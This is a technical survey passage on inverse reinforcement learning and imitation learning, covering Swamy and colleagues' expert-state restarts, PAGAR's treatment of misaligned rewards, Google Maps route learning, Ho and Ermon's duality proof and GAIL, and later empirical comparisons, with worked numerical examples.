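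Here J is the expected return and π_E is the expert's policy. One player looks for the reward on which the expert beats the learner by the most, and the other trains the learner to close that gap. If the largest gap is close to zero, the learner does nearly as well as the expert on every reward in the class, which includes the true reward if the class is large enough. The usual algorithms then return the policy from whichever round did best on validation data, so no separate second step is needed to train one.

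This loop can require a very large number of interactions with the environment. If a lock opens only after one particular sequence of T actions, with no feedback along the way, a learner that explores by trial and error may have to try most of the |A|ᵀ possible sequences, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and thirty steps, there are more than a billion sequences. Swamy and colleagues prove that ordinary IRL can need a number of interactions that grows as |A|ᵀ just to learn a policy whose return falls short of the expert's by at most half the maximum possible return. They find this odd because imitating an expert ought to be easier than reinforcement learning, yet the loop solves a reinforcement learning problem many times.

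Learning soft action values directly and calculating a reward from them avoids the loop. Swamy and colleagues object that action values depend on the environment's transitions, so the learner uses data to learn the transitions and then subtracts them out. They also doubt that this approach gives consistent rewards when the recordings come from environments with different transitions.

### Restarting from the expert's states

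Swamy and colleagues keep the inferred reward but make training more efficient. The recordings show which states a competent policy passes through, so the learner can start its practice in those states without first discovering how to reach them.

One of their two algorithms works backwards. It places the learner in states that the expert reached at the last step and trains a policy for that step alone. It then moves to the states of the step before, tries actions there, and lets the policy it has already trained finish the episode. The process continues until it reaches the start. The other algorithm picks a random time step in each practice episode and trains a single policy for all of them. In both, the number of interactions per round is at most of the order of

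log(|Π||F|/δ) · T³ |A|² / ε²

where |Π| and |F| are the sizes of the policy and reward classes, ε is the training error the designer will accept, and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. T now appears as a power instead of an exponent.

With restarts, the learner practises from the expert's states, but when it runs alone, an early mistake can take it somewhere it has never practised. Swamy and colleagues show that its return can fall short of the expert's by as much as ε̄T², where ε̄ is the average training error and T is the number of steps, and that no better general bound is possible. For ordinary IRL, the bound is ε̄T, with the error measured from the normal starting states. If both errors are 0.001 and there are 100 steps, the bound is 10 with restarts and 0.1 for ordinary IRL.

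Behaviour cloning has the same quadratic worst case and needs no interaction, so restarts are only worth using if they have some other advantage. Swamy and colleagues illustrate one with a track of three rows. The learner can move up, move down or stay in its row, and the goal is to remain in the top two rows. The expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips downwards, and all later policies go straight. A cloned policy goes straight on the first step, because the expert did. If the probability of a slip is 0.1 and the track has 100 steps, its expected loss is 0.1 · 99, or 9.9. A learner that practises the rest of the episode finds that moving up first makes the slip harmless, so its expected loss is zero.

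In practice they mix the two kinds of start in a method called FILTER. The learner starts in one of the expert's states with probability α, and normally otherwise. Its shortfall is at most the smaller of the two bounds, each calculated with its own training error. However, they could not prove how well training on a fixed mixture controls both errors.

They tested FILTER on simulated walking robots and on two tasks in which a four-legged robot must cross a large maze. The learners had 25 demonstrations for each walking task. On four of the five tasks, FILTER found strong policies significantly faster than a well-tuned version of the ordinary loop, and it ended up outperforming cloning. For walking, it worked best to start from the expert's states half the time. In the mazes, where exploration is hard, starting from those states every time worked better.

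In the walking comparison, simple behaviour cloning already matched the expert with 25 clean demonstrations, so Swamy and colleagues made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's chosen action with a random one. The expert recordings contained no such disturbances. The results therefore show an advantage when something pushes the learner off the expert's path, but they show little about settings with fewer disturbances where cloning suffices. FILTER also requires placing the learner in a chosen state, which most simulators allow but which may be impossible with a physical robot.

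### Exploiting errors in the reward

A more efficient and thorough search for high reward also finds the reward's errors more easily. The demonstrations constrain the reward mainly through what the expert did, but the learner may try anything. If a behaviour the expert would have rejected scores well, training will steer the learner towards it.

*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) defines this failure by comparing policies' expected returns with their success at the task. A reward is aligned with a task if there is a top range of expected returns in which every policy succeeds and a lower range in which every policy fails. Policies between the two ranges may do either. A reward that doesn't meet this condition is misaligned. It follows that an inferred reward is misaligned exactly when its best policy fails the task. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) uses a stricter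 test, in which every acceptable policy must score higher than every unacceptable one. A reward can fail this test even if its best policy succeeds, because an unacceptable policy may still score higher than some other acceptable one.

They attribute misalignment partly to the ambiguity of rewards and to false assumptions about how the expert behaves. The expert may also have worked in an environment with different transitions. Even when the recordings are representative, having only a few can lead to a reward whose best policy does badly under the expert's own reward.

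In their worked example, the only decision that matters is how often to choose a certain action at the start. A policy must visit each of two states, s₂ and s₆, with a probability of at least 0.5 within five steps, which requires choosing that action between 50% and about 70% of the time. Each candidate reward is a weighted average of two rewards, one that gives a point for being in s₂ and one that gives a point for being in s₆. Maximum entropy IRL puts all the weight on s₂. The best policy for that reward always chooses the action, so it reaches s₆ with a probability below 0.25 and fails the requirement.

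Much of the trouble here comes from the greedy second step. For any fixed reward in a Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is optimal, but this task requires a random mix of two actions, so no choice of weights would make greedy optimisation reliably succeed. At best, the two actions would tie, and the learner might happen to mix them in the right proportions.

Zhou and Li's remedy, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), trains the policy on a set of plausible rewards. They keep every reward that explains the demonstrations well enough, according to a cut-off the designer chooses. For each one they calculate the policy's regret:

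regret(π, r) = (best expected return under r) − (expected return of π under r)

The learner then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the set. In practice, a second policy, the antagonist, trains on the current reward to estimate the best return, while the algorithm searches for the reward under which the first policy's regret is largest.

In the unlucky sample from earlier, six out of ten demonstrations avoid y, so the average log-likelihood of a demonstration is 0.6θ − log(2e^θ + 1). If the cut-off is just low enough to admit the true value, θ = 1, the set runs from about −1.48 to 1. A learner that avoids y with probability m has a regret of 1 − m at the top of this range and 1.48m at the bottom. These are equal when m is about 0.40, so the learner's true return is also about 0.40. This is better than greedy training on the single best estimate, which returned 0,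 but copying the demonstrators would have returned 0.6.

This is a hard case for PAGAR. Its guarantees hold only if some policy performs well under all the candidate rewards, but these candidates disagree about whether y is good or bad, and Zhou and Li note that no policy can do well under both a reward and its opposite. They suggest starting with a small set of rewards and adjusting it according to the results, which requires somebody who can tell whether the learner has succeeded.

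The PAGAR experiments used small grid mazes where the learner sees only the area in front of it. In one maze it must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a target, and in another it must find the opening in a wall. With ten demonstrations, PAGAR reached high returns after less practice than the methods it built on, and with one demonstration it kept its advantage over the only method compared. PAGAR also did better when the demonstrations came from the maze with one wall and the learner trained in mazes with more walls or four rooms. On simulated robots it needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same performance, about half as many for a robot that runs on two legs. These results test the explanation only indirectly, since a learner can improve for reasons other than escaping a misaligned reward.

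### The reward as a description of the task

The classic reason for inferring a reward despite these drawbacks comes from Ng and Russell. In a sentence that Swamy and colleagues quote, they describe the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They call this a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning, so they are assuming it, not claiming to have proved it.

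In route finding, a reward can be more succinct than a policy because the destination changes with every trip. A driver may dislike tolls and left turns wherever the trip ends, but the right action at a junction depends on the destination. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) count the entries needed to store each as a table. With S road segments and A possible turns from each, a reward needs about S · A entries and a policy covering every destination needs about S² · A. For 1,000 segments and three turns, the reward needs about 3,000 entries and the policy about 3 million. A neural network that takes the destination as an input could compress the policy, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

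Robustness and transferability matter when something changes. If a road closes, a planner with the same reward can calculate a new route, while a recorded habit of turning onto that road is useless. This argument assumes that the observer has inferred a reward that stays correct after the change. A later section covers the proofs about when this is possible.

Abbeel and Ng gave a more practical argument in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They showed that their algorithm finishes after a small number of rounds and produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even if it never finds that reward. The guarantee requires the reward to be linear in the features. If w is the vector of true weights and the learner's expected feature totals differ from the expert's by a vector of length at most ε, their returns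 differ by at most ε times the length of w.

In the small problem, a policy could go short with probability 0.845 and otherwise go long and always pick y. The expert picks x most of the time, but both have an average feature total of 0.845, so their returns are equal for every value of θ. Errors in the inferred weights therefore need not harm a policy trained on the inferred reward. Critics can use this to argue that if the policy can be good when the reward is wrong, the reward has served only as a tool for matching totals, and one could try to match them without it.

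Swamy and colleagues describe two more benefits. A small reward class limits the learner to policies that make sense under some reward in the class, which may reduce the data it needs. A learner that practises in the environment also encounters the consequences of its own mistakes during training, so they are not new to it later. This second benefit comes from the practice, so direct imitation by matching visits offers it too.

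### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the largest test of these arguments in a real setting. They tried to learn travellers' preferences from the routes people took on a road network with about 200 million states. The data came from trips people made over two weeks while using navigation, with identifying details removed. They used about 110 million routes for training and another 10 million for validation.

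To make the computation feasible, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, trained a separate reward model for each, and merged road segments where a driver has no choice of turn. Their method, receding horizon inverse planning, also changes the assumption about behaviour. It assumes that a traveller chooses probabilistically among all routes for the next H decisions and takes the best route after that. The method is equivalent to maximum entropy IRL when H is infinite, to the model with ordinary values from the previous section when H is 1, and to maximum margin planning when H is 0. In their tests, a horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan this way too.

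In the second step, the system greedily picks the route with the highest total reward instead of reproducing the randomness in travellers' choices, because Google wants to recommend the best route. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that the system calculates and stores the reward of every road segment in advance, so an ordinary graph search can find that route when somebody asks for directions. A learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues consider too slow for many online services.

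The metric was how often the recommended route exactly matched the traveller's. The largest reward model combines a neural network with a separate adjustable number for every road segment. The linear model uses a weighted sum of road features.

| Method | Driving, nine test cities | Two-wheelers, nine test cities | Driving, worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
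| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| Maximum entropy, linear reward | 45.2% | 49.1% | – |
| Maximum entropy, largest reward model | 50.1% | 54.9% | – |
| Receding horizon, linear reward | 45.5% | 49.4% | – |
| Receding horizon, largest reward model | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report relative improvements over the hand-tuned penalties of 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters. In absolute terms, the gain for driving worldwide is just under seven percentage points. The figure for two-wheelers comes from the nine cities because worldwide data were not available. Barnes and colleagues also report improvements for users in live experiments, but give no figures.

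The gain is substantial for a service that engineers had already tuned by hand, and most of it came from the richer reward model. Changing the behaviour assumption made well under one percentage point of difference for driving. With the receding horizon method, the linear reward matched 45.5% of driving routes in the test cities, a neural network alone 46.3%, and a linear model with a separate number for each segment 49.3%. This complicates the claim about succinctness, because the best reward has 360 million parameters, nearly two for each state, and many of them describe one particular piece of road. They can be reused for any destination on the same map, but they don't help with a road that nobody has driven yet. Even the regional models lose some accuracy elsewhere, and one trained on Barcelona lost 9.1% when the researchers tried it in Syracuse, New York.

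All of the study's learned baselines infer a reward, so we cannot tell from its accuracy figures whether direct imitation would have matched fewer trips. The study's main evidence for learning a reward is that the stored rewards work for any destination and allow fast searches.

### Rewards that people can inspect and correct

Engineers can also inspect a reward. Barnes describes a road in Nottingham that Google's data marked as private because of a large gate. The gate is almost never closed, but Google Maps was sending drivers on a long detour. Because many people drove through anyway, the learned model placed a large positive reward on the gated segment, and the recommended route changed. Engineers can find similar mistakes by looking for segments where the learned reward differs sharply from the older hand-tuned one. A policy that turned towards the gate would have been harder to diagnose,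 because the reason for the turn could lie anywhere further along the road.

The large reward compensates for an error in the map. It is useful for routing but misleading as a measure of what drivers want, because drivers in Nottingham have no special liking for gates. An engineer who corrected the map but kept the reward would send too many people past the gate.

In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) take the idea of an editable reward much further. They object that current methods for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, store the results of safety training in the weights of a single policy. Developers cannot easily inspect those results, correct them or transfer them to the next system, so they have to start again. The criticism also applies to ordinary IRL, because it adjusts the reward and the policy together, and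 parts of the environment that the policy never explores may have no sensible reward.

They propose learning the reward from expert data alone, before training any policy. A model assigns high scores to states that resemble the expert's and low scores to others, including known bad examples where these exist. A separate function converts the scores into rewards, so developers can change the strength of the reward without retraining the model. Automated testers would then search for states with unjustified high rewards, and human experts would judge the most important cases. Each correction would have to pass tests against a library of behaviour known to be good.

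The proposal appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, and its example is a toy world in which the process finds and repairs one spurious region of high reward. Unlike the rewards in the previous section, its reward measures how closely a state resembles the expert's data, with no assumption about what the expert was trying to achieve, so a rare but excellent state could score poorly. The proposal adds to the case for two steps because separating them lets people examine and repair the reward before any learner starts to exploit it.

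### Tolls, closures and welfare

For some purposes the policy doesn't matter. A transport planner considering a toll wants to know how many people will change their route and how much worse off they will be. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, argue that what is learned has to suit the question. A policy may be enough to predict trips under present conditions, but claims about values of time or welfare (how well off people are) require utilities, the economist's counterpart of rewards. If the toll shifts enough traffic to change congestion, the planner also needs a model of how travellers affect one another.

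The small problem shows what a utility adds. An economist would read the expert as somebody who always chooses the best action after seeing random shocks. On that reading, the soft value of the starting state, log(2e + 1) = 1.862, is the average benefit of the whole choice. If a toll lowers the value of "long" by 0.5, the share of people going long falls from 0.578 to 0.453, and the average benefit falls to 1.604. The loss of 0.258 per person is less than 0.5 because some people were not going long anyway and others switch to avoid the toll.

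The original choice probabilities give the same loss, since −log(0.422 + 0.578 · e^−0.5) is also 0.258. The policy is therefore enough to compute the loss, provided that the behaviour assumption holds and the toll is expressed in units of utility. Real tolls are charged in money, and to convert money into utility the planner has to know how strongly people weigh money against time and convenience. The planner cannot get this from the action probabilities of a cloned policy alone. An economist would estimate it from how choices vary with price, as one of the weights in the reward.

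An inferred reward does not automatically answer such questions either. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can reflect recording errors, unavailable routes and congestion, as the reward in Nottingham reflected an error in the map. It may reproduce today's traffic closely but still forecast the response to a toll poorly. Their review, which covers work up to August 2026, finds strong evidence that these models can plan over large networks and learn how rewards vary with circumstances. Evidence from actual interventions, such as a new toll or a closed road, remains limited.

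## The argument from duality: two steps amount to matching the expert's visits

A transport planner may need the reward itself, but someone who only wants a policy can ask which policy the two steps produce. Ho and Ermon showed that, for maximum causal entropy IRL, it is the one whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's, after allowing for a bonus for randomness. The restrictions on the reward determine what "closest" means. With no restrictions, the learner visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. The goal of matching the expert's visits can be stated without a reward, so one can try to reach it directly, which is what direct imitation means in this version of the argument.

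The proof uses duality, a tool from optimisation. A problem with constraints has a dual, a second problem in which the unknowns are weights on violations of those constraints. Here the original problem is to match the expert's visits, and the weights are rewards.

### One function for both steps

Ho and Ermon write the argument in costs. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, restate it in rewards. Write ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure and ρ_π for the learner's, and set β to 1. Both steps then optimise the same function:

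L(π, r) = Σ r(s, a) [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)] − H(π) − ψ(r), summed over state-action pairs

The sum is how much more reward the expert gets than the learner under the reward function r. H(π) is the learner's causal entropy, and ψ(r) is a regulariser, a penalty the designer places on unwanted reward functions.

1. Inverse reinforcement learning finds, for each candidate reward, the policy that makes L smallest. It then picks the reward for which this minimum is largest.
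2. Reinforcement learning keeps that reward and returns the policy that makes L smallest. The expert's return and ψ(r) are now constants, so this is ordinary soft optimisation.

Suppose we reverse the order in the first step. For each policy, we look for the reward that makes L largest, and then pick the policy for which this maximum is smallest. The part of the maximum that depends on the reward is

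ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) = max over r of { Σ r(s, a) [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)] − ψ(r) }

Mathematicians call ψ* the convex conjugate of ψ. It depends only on the gap between the two sets of visits, because the maximum has already used up the reward. Ho and Ermon's Proposition 3.2 states that the two steps together give the same policy as the reversed problem:

RL(IRL(π_E)) = the policy that minimises ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π) − H(π)

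(Song and colleagues keep the order of the cost version, ρ_π − ρ_E, which makes no difference if ψ treats a reward and its negative alike.)

### Why the order does not matter

The order of moves matters in many games, such as rock, paper, scissors, where whoever moves second wins. A minimax theorem guarantees that the order makes no difference if L is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's, both players choose from convex sets, and one of those sets is closed and bounded.

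The problem is easier to work with in terms of visits than in terms of policies. In the small problem, if p is the probability of "short" and q is the probability of x, the expected return is p + (1 − p)q, which contains the product pq. In terms of visits, the same return is ρ(start, short) + ρ(second state, x). Returns are always linear in visits, and the possible occupancy measures form a convex set. Policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, at least in states that the policy reaches, so one can solve the problem in visits and translate the answer back into a policy.

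Entropy also has a form in terms of visits:

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s, a) log [ρ(s, a)/ρ(s)], where ρ(s) is the total number of visits to s

Ho and Ermon prove that this entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, so a mixture of two different occupancy measures has more entropy than the average of their entropies. For example, always going short has zero entropy, and so does always going long and picking x. An equal mixture of their visits has entropy log 2.

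L therefore has a saddle point, a pair of policy and reward in which each is the best response to the other. Inferring the reward finds one coordinate of this point, and training the policy finds the other. Strict concavity ensures that only one policy is optimal for the inferred reward. Without it, training might return an equally good policy that isn't part of the saddle point.

### The reward as a price on visits

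When ψ is constant, every reward is equally acceptable, and Corollary 3.2.1 states that the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's. Ho and Ermon prove this directly with Lagrange multipliers. They begin with a problem that contains no reward:

minimise −H(ρ), subject to ρ(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) for every state and action

Only ρ_E satisfies the constraints, so the answer is obvious. The useful part is what happens to the constraints.

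1. Give each constraint a multiplier r(s, a) and add it to the objective. This gives −H(ρ) + Σ r(s, a) [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ(s, a)], which is L without the regulariser.
2. The dual problem is to minimise this over ρ for fixed multipliers, then maximise over the multipliers. That is IRL with an unrestricted reward, so the inferred reward is a set of optimal multipliers.
3. The set of occupancy measures is convex and so is −H. The original problem and its dual therefore have the same optimal value, and ρ_E minimises the expression in step 1 when the multipliers are optimal.
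4. Because −H is strictly convex, no other occupancy measure does. Training a policy on the inferred reward means finding this minimiser, so the trained policy has the expert's visits.

Each multiplier acts as the reward for an action. If the learner takes an action less often than the expert, its reward goes up until the learner takes it as often as the expert does. The fitting loop described earlier adjusts rewards in this way, a procedure called dual ascent, and has to solve a reinforcement learning problem after each adjustment.

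In the small problem, an unrestricted reward has four entries. The soft-optimal policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(return). It therefore reproduces the expert's visits whenever r(x) − r(y) = 1 and r(short) = r(long) + r(x), and many rewards meet both conditions.

| Reward | short | long | x | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One unit moved from "long" to x and y | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
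| Logarithm of the expert's policy | −0.862 | −0.549 | −0.313 | −1.313 |

Under each of them, the smallest value of L is −1.017, which is minus the expert's causal entropy, as duality requires. The last row shows that the first step need not discover what the expert wants. Its reward just restates the expert's action probabilities, yet it is as good a solution as the true reward and leads to the same policy.

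### When the equivalence holds

The regulariser must be convex over the space of all reward functions. Limiting rewards to weighted sums of features meets this condition if the permitted weights form a convex set. The rewards that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not form a convex set, so the proposition doesn't directly cover them.

Both steps must use the same environment and the same weight on entropy. If the learner trains greedily on the true reward, it never visits y, while the expert ends up there in 15.5% of episodes. The proposition implies that the reward is not needed to reproduce the expert under unchanged conditions, but it does not cover several of the other uses that people gave for inferring a reward, such as recommending the best route instead of a typical one, or planning around a closed road.

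Both optimisations must also be exact, and an optimal reward must exist. If the expert never picks y, for example, no finite reward is optimal. A soft learner picks every action with nonzero probability, so lowering the reward of y further always brings the learner's visits a little closer to the expert's.

Matching the expert exactly also requires the expert's true visit frequencies. If only a sample is available, a learner with an unrestricted reward matches the sample instead. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the recordings, and Ho and Ermon point out that a learner that matched the sample exactly could never visit them. If transitions are random, the recorded frequencies may also be impossible to achieve. In the earlier example, where seven of ten drivers reached the scenic road instead of the expected five, no policy can reproduce both the drivers' turns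 and their arrivals.

The argument also assumes a single learner. Song and colleagues extend it to Markov games, in which several agents act at once and each has its own reward. Training then means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. A game can have several equilibria, so they must assume that the inferred rewards lead to only one. Their theorem compares each learner's visits with its expert's when all the other agents follow expert policies. Those policies are unavailable during training, so their practical algorithm compares the joint visits of all the learners with the joint visits of all the experts.

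### What the choice of regulariser does

Exact matching is impractical with limited data, so Ho and Ermon look for regularisers that penalise differences more gently. Several existing methods are special cases of this approach.

| Rewards allowed | What the learner minimises, apart from −H(π) |
| --- | --- |
| Any | Infinite unless all visits match |
| Weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between the expert's and the learner's feature totals |
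| Weighted averages of features | The learner's largest shortfall on any one feature |
| Any positive reward, with a penalty for low rewards on the expert's pairs | Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of visits |

The two middle rows are forms of apprenticeship learning. Abbeel and Ng used the class with bounded weights, and Umar Syed and Robert Schapire used the weighted averages. These methods scale well, but a narrow reward class can hide differences in behavior. In the small problem, suppose ten recordings contain "short" five times, "long, then x" three times and "long, then y" twice. An unrestricted reward reproduces these proportions. The class with one feature captures only that eight recordings avoid y, and gives proportions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

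A tight bound on the weights also keeps the learner's feature total below the expert's. If θ could be at most 0.5, the fitted reward would have θ = 0.5 even with unlimited data, and the learner's total would be 0.767, compared with the expert's 0.845. Ho and Ermon conclude that apprenticeship learning may fail to imitate the expert because it has to encode the expert's behaviour as a reward in the allowed class, and sometimes no reward in that class explains the behaviour well.

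### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The last row of the table is Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Converted to rewards, its regulariser is the average of g(r) over the expert's visits, where

g(r) = r − log(1 − e^(−r)) for r above 0, and infinity otherwise

To see what this does, substitute it into the definition of ψ*. The expert's term ρ_E · r cancels against the r in g(r), which leaves

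max over r of Σ { ρ_E(s, a) log(1 − e^(−r(s, a))) − ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a) }

Now write D for e^(−r), a number between 0 and 1. The expression becomes

max over D of Σ { ρ_E(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a)) + ρ_π(s, a) log D(s, a) }

This is the usual score for a classifier that looks at a state-action pair and estimates the probability D that it came from the learner. The best possible classifier outputs D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E). Its score is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of visits with the average of the two:

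JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) = KL(ρ_π‖m) + KL(ρ_E‖m), where m = (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2

The divergence is zero only when the visits agree, so the method can in principle imitate any expert exactly. It resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images while another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator. Training repeats three steps:

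1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that it better separates the learner's pairs from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, with −log D as the reward.

For the policy step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Their theory assumes endless discounted episodes, in which every policy makes the same total number of visits. In the small problem, we can make the totals equal by adding a pause after "short", so that every episode has two steps. We also assume that the learner starts by choosing its actions with coin tosses and that the discriminator is as good as possible.

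| State and action | Expert's visits | Learner's visits | D | Reward, −log D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start, short | 0.422 | 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.612 |
| pause after "short" | 0.422 | 0.5 | 0.542 | 0.612 |
| start, long | 0.578 | 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.768 |
| second state, x | 0.422 | 0.25 | 0.372 | 0.989 |
| second state, y | 0.155 | 0.25 | 0.617 | 0.483 |

"Long, then x" now earns a reward of 1.757, compared with 1.225 for "short" and 1.251 for "long, then y", so the learner shifts towards x, which it was visiting too rarely. Each step is small because a learner that optimised this reward fully and greedily would go long and pick x every time, and the next discriminator would have to correct it. Once the learner's visits match the expert's, D is ½ everywhere and every action earns the same reward, 0.693.

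### The experiments of 2016

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They trained the expert policies with TRPO on each task's true reward, and kept about 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. They compared GAIL with behaviour cloning and the two kinds of apprenticeship learning in the table above. They allowed the same amount of interaction with the environment for each of the last three methods in the table below.

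| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature distance | Largest shortfall | GAIL | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Walker | 25 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
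| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | – | – | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | – | – | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in almost every test, often with very little expert data. Four HalfCheetah demonstrations, for instance, contain only about 200 examples. Reacher, in which a simple arm moves to a target, was an exception where cloning needed less data. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's Reacher score with four demonstrations to −32.4, still well below cloning's.

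GAIL's advantage over apprenticeship learning fits the theory, since those methods can only match a limited set of features. Its advantage over cloning is harder to interpret. GAIL practiced in the environment for 25 million steps on most of the robot tasks and 75 million on Humanoid, while cloning had no practice. The short excerpts also gave cloning few examples to learn from. On similar walking robots, Swamy and colleagues found that cloning matched the expert with 25 clean demonstrations. Ho and Ermon also averaged over repeated training runs only for the simpler tasks, not for the five most complex robots.

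### Later comparisons

Two large comparisons from 2021 were less favourable to adversarial methods. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, with demonstrations from both people and trained policies. They found that artificial demonstrations, the only kind used in the 2016 experiments, are a poor substitute for human ones, so an algorithm selected on artificial demonstrations may do badly with human ones.

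Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, implemented GAIL and related algorithms in the same set-up and tuned them automatically for a fair comparison. Their main recommendation was to consider methods without adversarial training, because GAIL can be unstable and hard to apply.

The discriminator can cause trouble early in training, when the learner often visits states the expert never visited. A good discriminator then recognises all of the learner's pairs, so D is close to 1 for each of them and the reward is close to zero whatever the learner does. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this removes the learning signal just when the learner needs it most. The methods they survey measure how far the learner's visits must be moved to turn them into the expert's, as if reshaping a pile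 of sand. This distance shows whether the learner is getting closer to the expert, even when it is still far away. But the designer has to decide what counts as a short distance between two states, and a poor choice gives the learner a misleading signal.

These are problems with one way of matching visits. They do not affect Proposition 3.2, but they weaken the practical case for skipping the reward, which was that learning a policy directly would be simpler.

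### How much of the reward is left

GAIL avoids training a policy to completion for every candidate reward, but it still needs reinforcement learning and, like any form of visit matching, interaction with an environment or a model of one. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. They suggest starting from a cloned policy to speed up training.

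A defender of the two-step route can also object that GAIL still uses a reward. Ho and Ermon themselves describe its discriminator as a local cost function for the policy. They note that GAIL and guided cost learning, an IRL method, both alternate between fitting a cost and improving a policy, though their derivations are completely different. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, classifies adversarial imitation as a kind of IRL.

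The reply is that the discriminator's reward measures the mismatch between the learner's policy and the expert's, so it changes whenever the learner does. In the small problem, x earned 0.989 in the first round because the learner was picking it too rarely. If the learner had started by picking x too often, x would have earned less than average. At the end every action earns 0.693, so a new learner trained on the final reward alone would learn nothing about the task. A soft learner trained from scratch on the reward that solves the dual problem, however, can recover the expert's policy.

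The reply seems right about what GAIL produces, because nobody could use its final discriminator to plan a route on a new road network. But the objection is right that the computation still relies on a reward-like signal and a lot of trial and error. Visit matching therefore removes the need to settle on a reward before training the policy, but it also leaves no reward to keep for other uses.

### Matching visits does not recover the reward

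Some methods match visits by learning action values instead of a discriminator. Kang and colleagues show that subtracting the value of the next state from these action values does not, in general, give a valid reward. The difference in return between the expert and the learner equals the average Bellman error over the expert's visits, where the Bellman error is the amount by which an action value violates the Bellman equation. Matching visits makes this average zero, but individual errors can remain because errors of opposite sign cancel.

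In the small problem, suppose a method assigns soft action values of 1 to "short", 1.313 to "long", 2 to x and 1 to y. The resulting policy is the expert's, so the visits match. But under the true reward, the values of x and y are both 1 too high. They give the second state a soft value of 2.313, so the Bellman equation gives 2.313 for "long", and the assigned 1.313 is 1 too low. Every visit to "long" leads to one visit to x or y, so the errors cancel on average. Subtracting future values gives rewards of −1 for "long", 2 for x and 1 for y, which is the second row of the earlier table.

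This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to imitate the expert. But an economist who wants to know what travellers gain from x would get the wrong answer, even with more data. Kang and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the reward of one action in each state.

### Imitation with a fixed reward

The reduction also works in the other direction, at least for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. Ciosek turns imitation into a single reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward, which is 1 for every state-action pair in the recordings and 0 for every other pair. Ruohan Wang and colleagues had proposed this reward in 2019 as a rule of thumb, and Ciosek proved that it works.

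If the expert is deterministic, earning 1 in a state means doing what the expert did there. A learner that agrees with the expert for many steps in a row will eventually visit states about as often as the expert does, wherever it began. How soon depends on the mixing time τ, the number of steps after which the starting state has mostly stopped mattering. Ciosek proves that the learner's long-run visit frequencies differ from the expert's by at most η, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of recorded steps N satisfies

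N ≥ max{800 |S|, 450 log(2/δ)} · τ³ / η²

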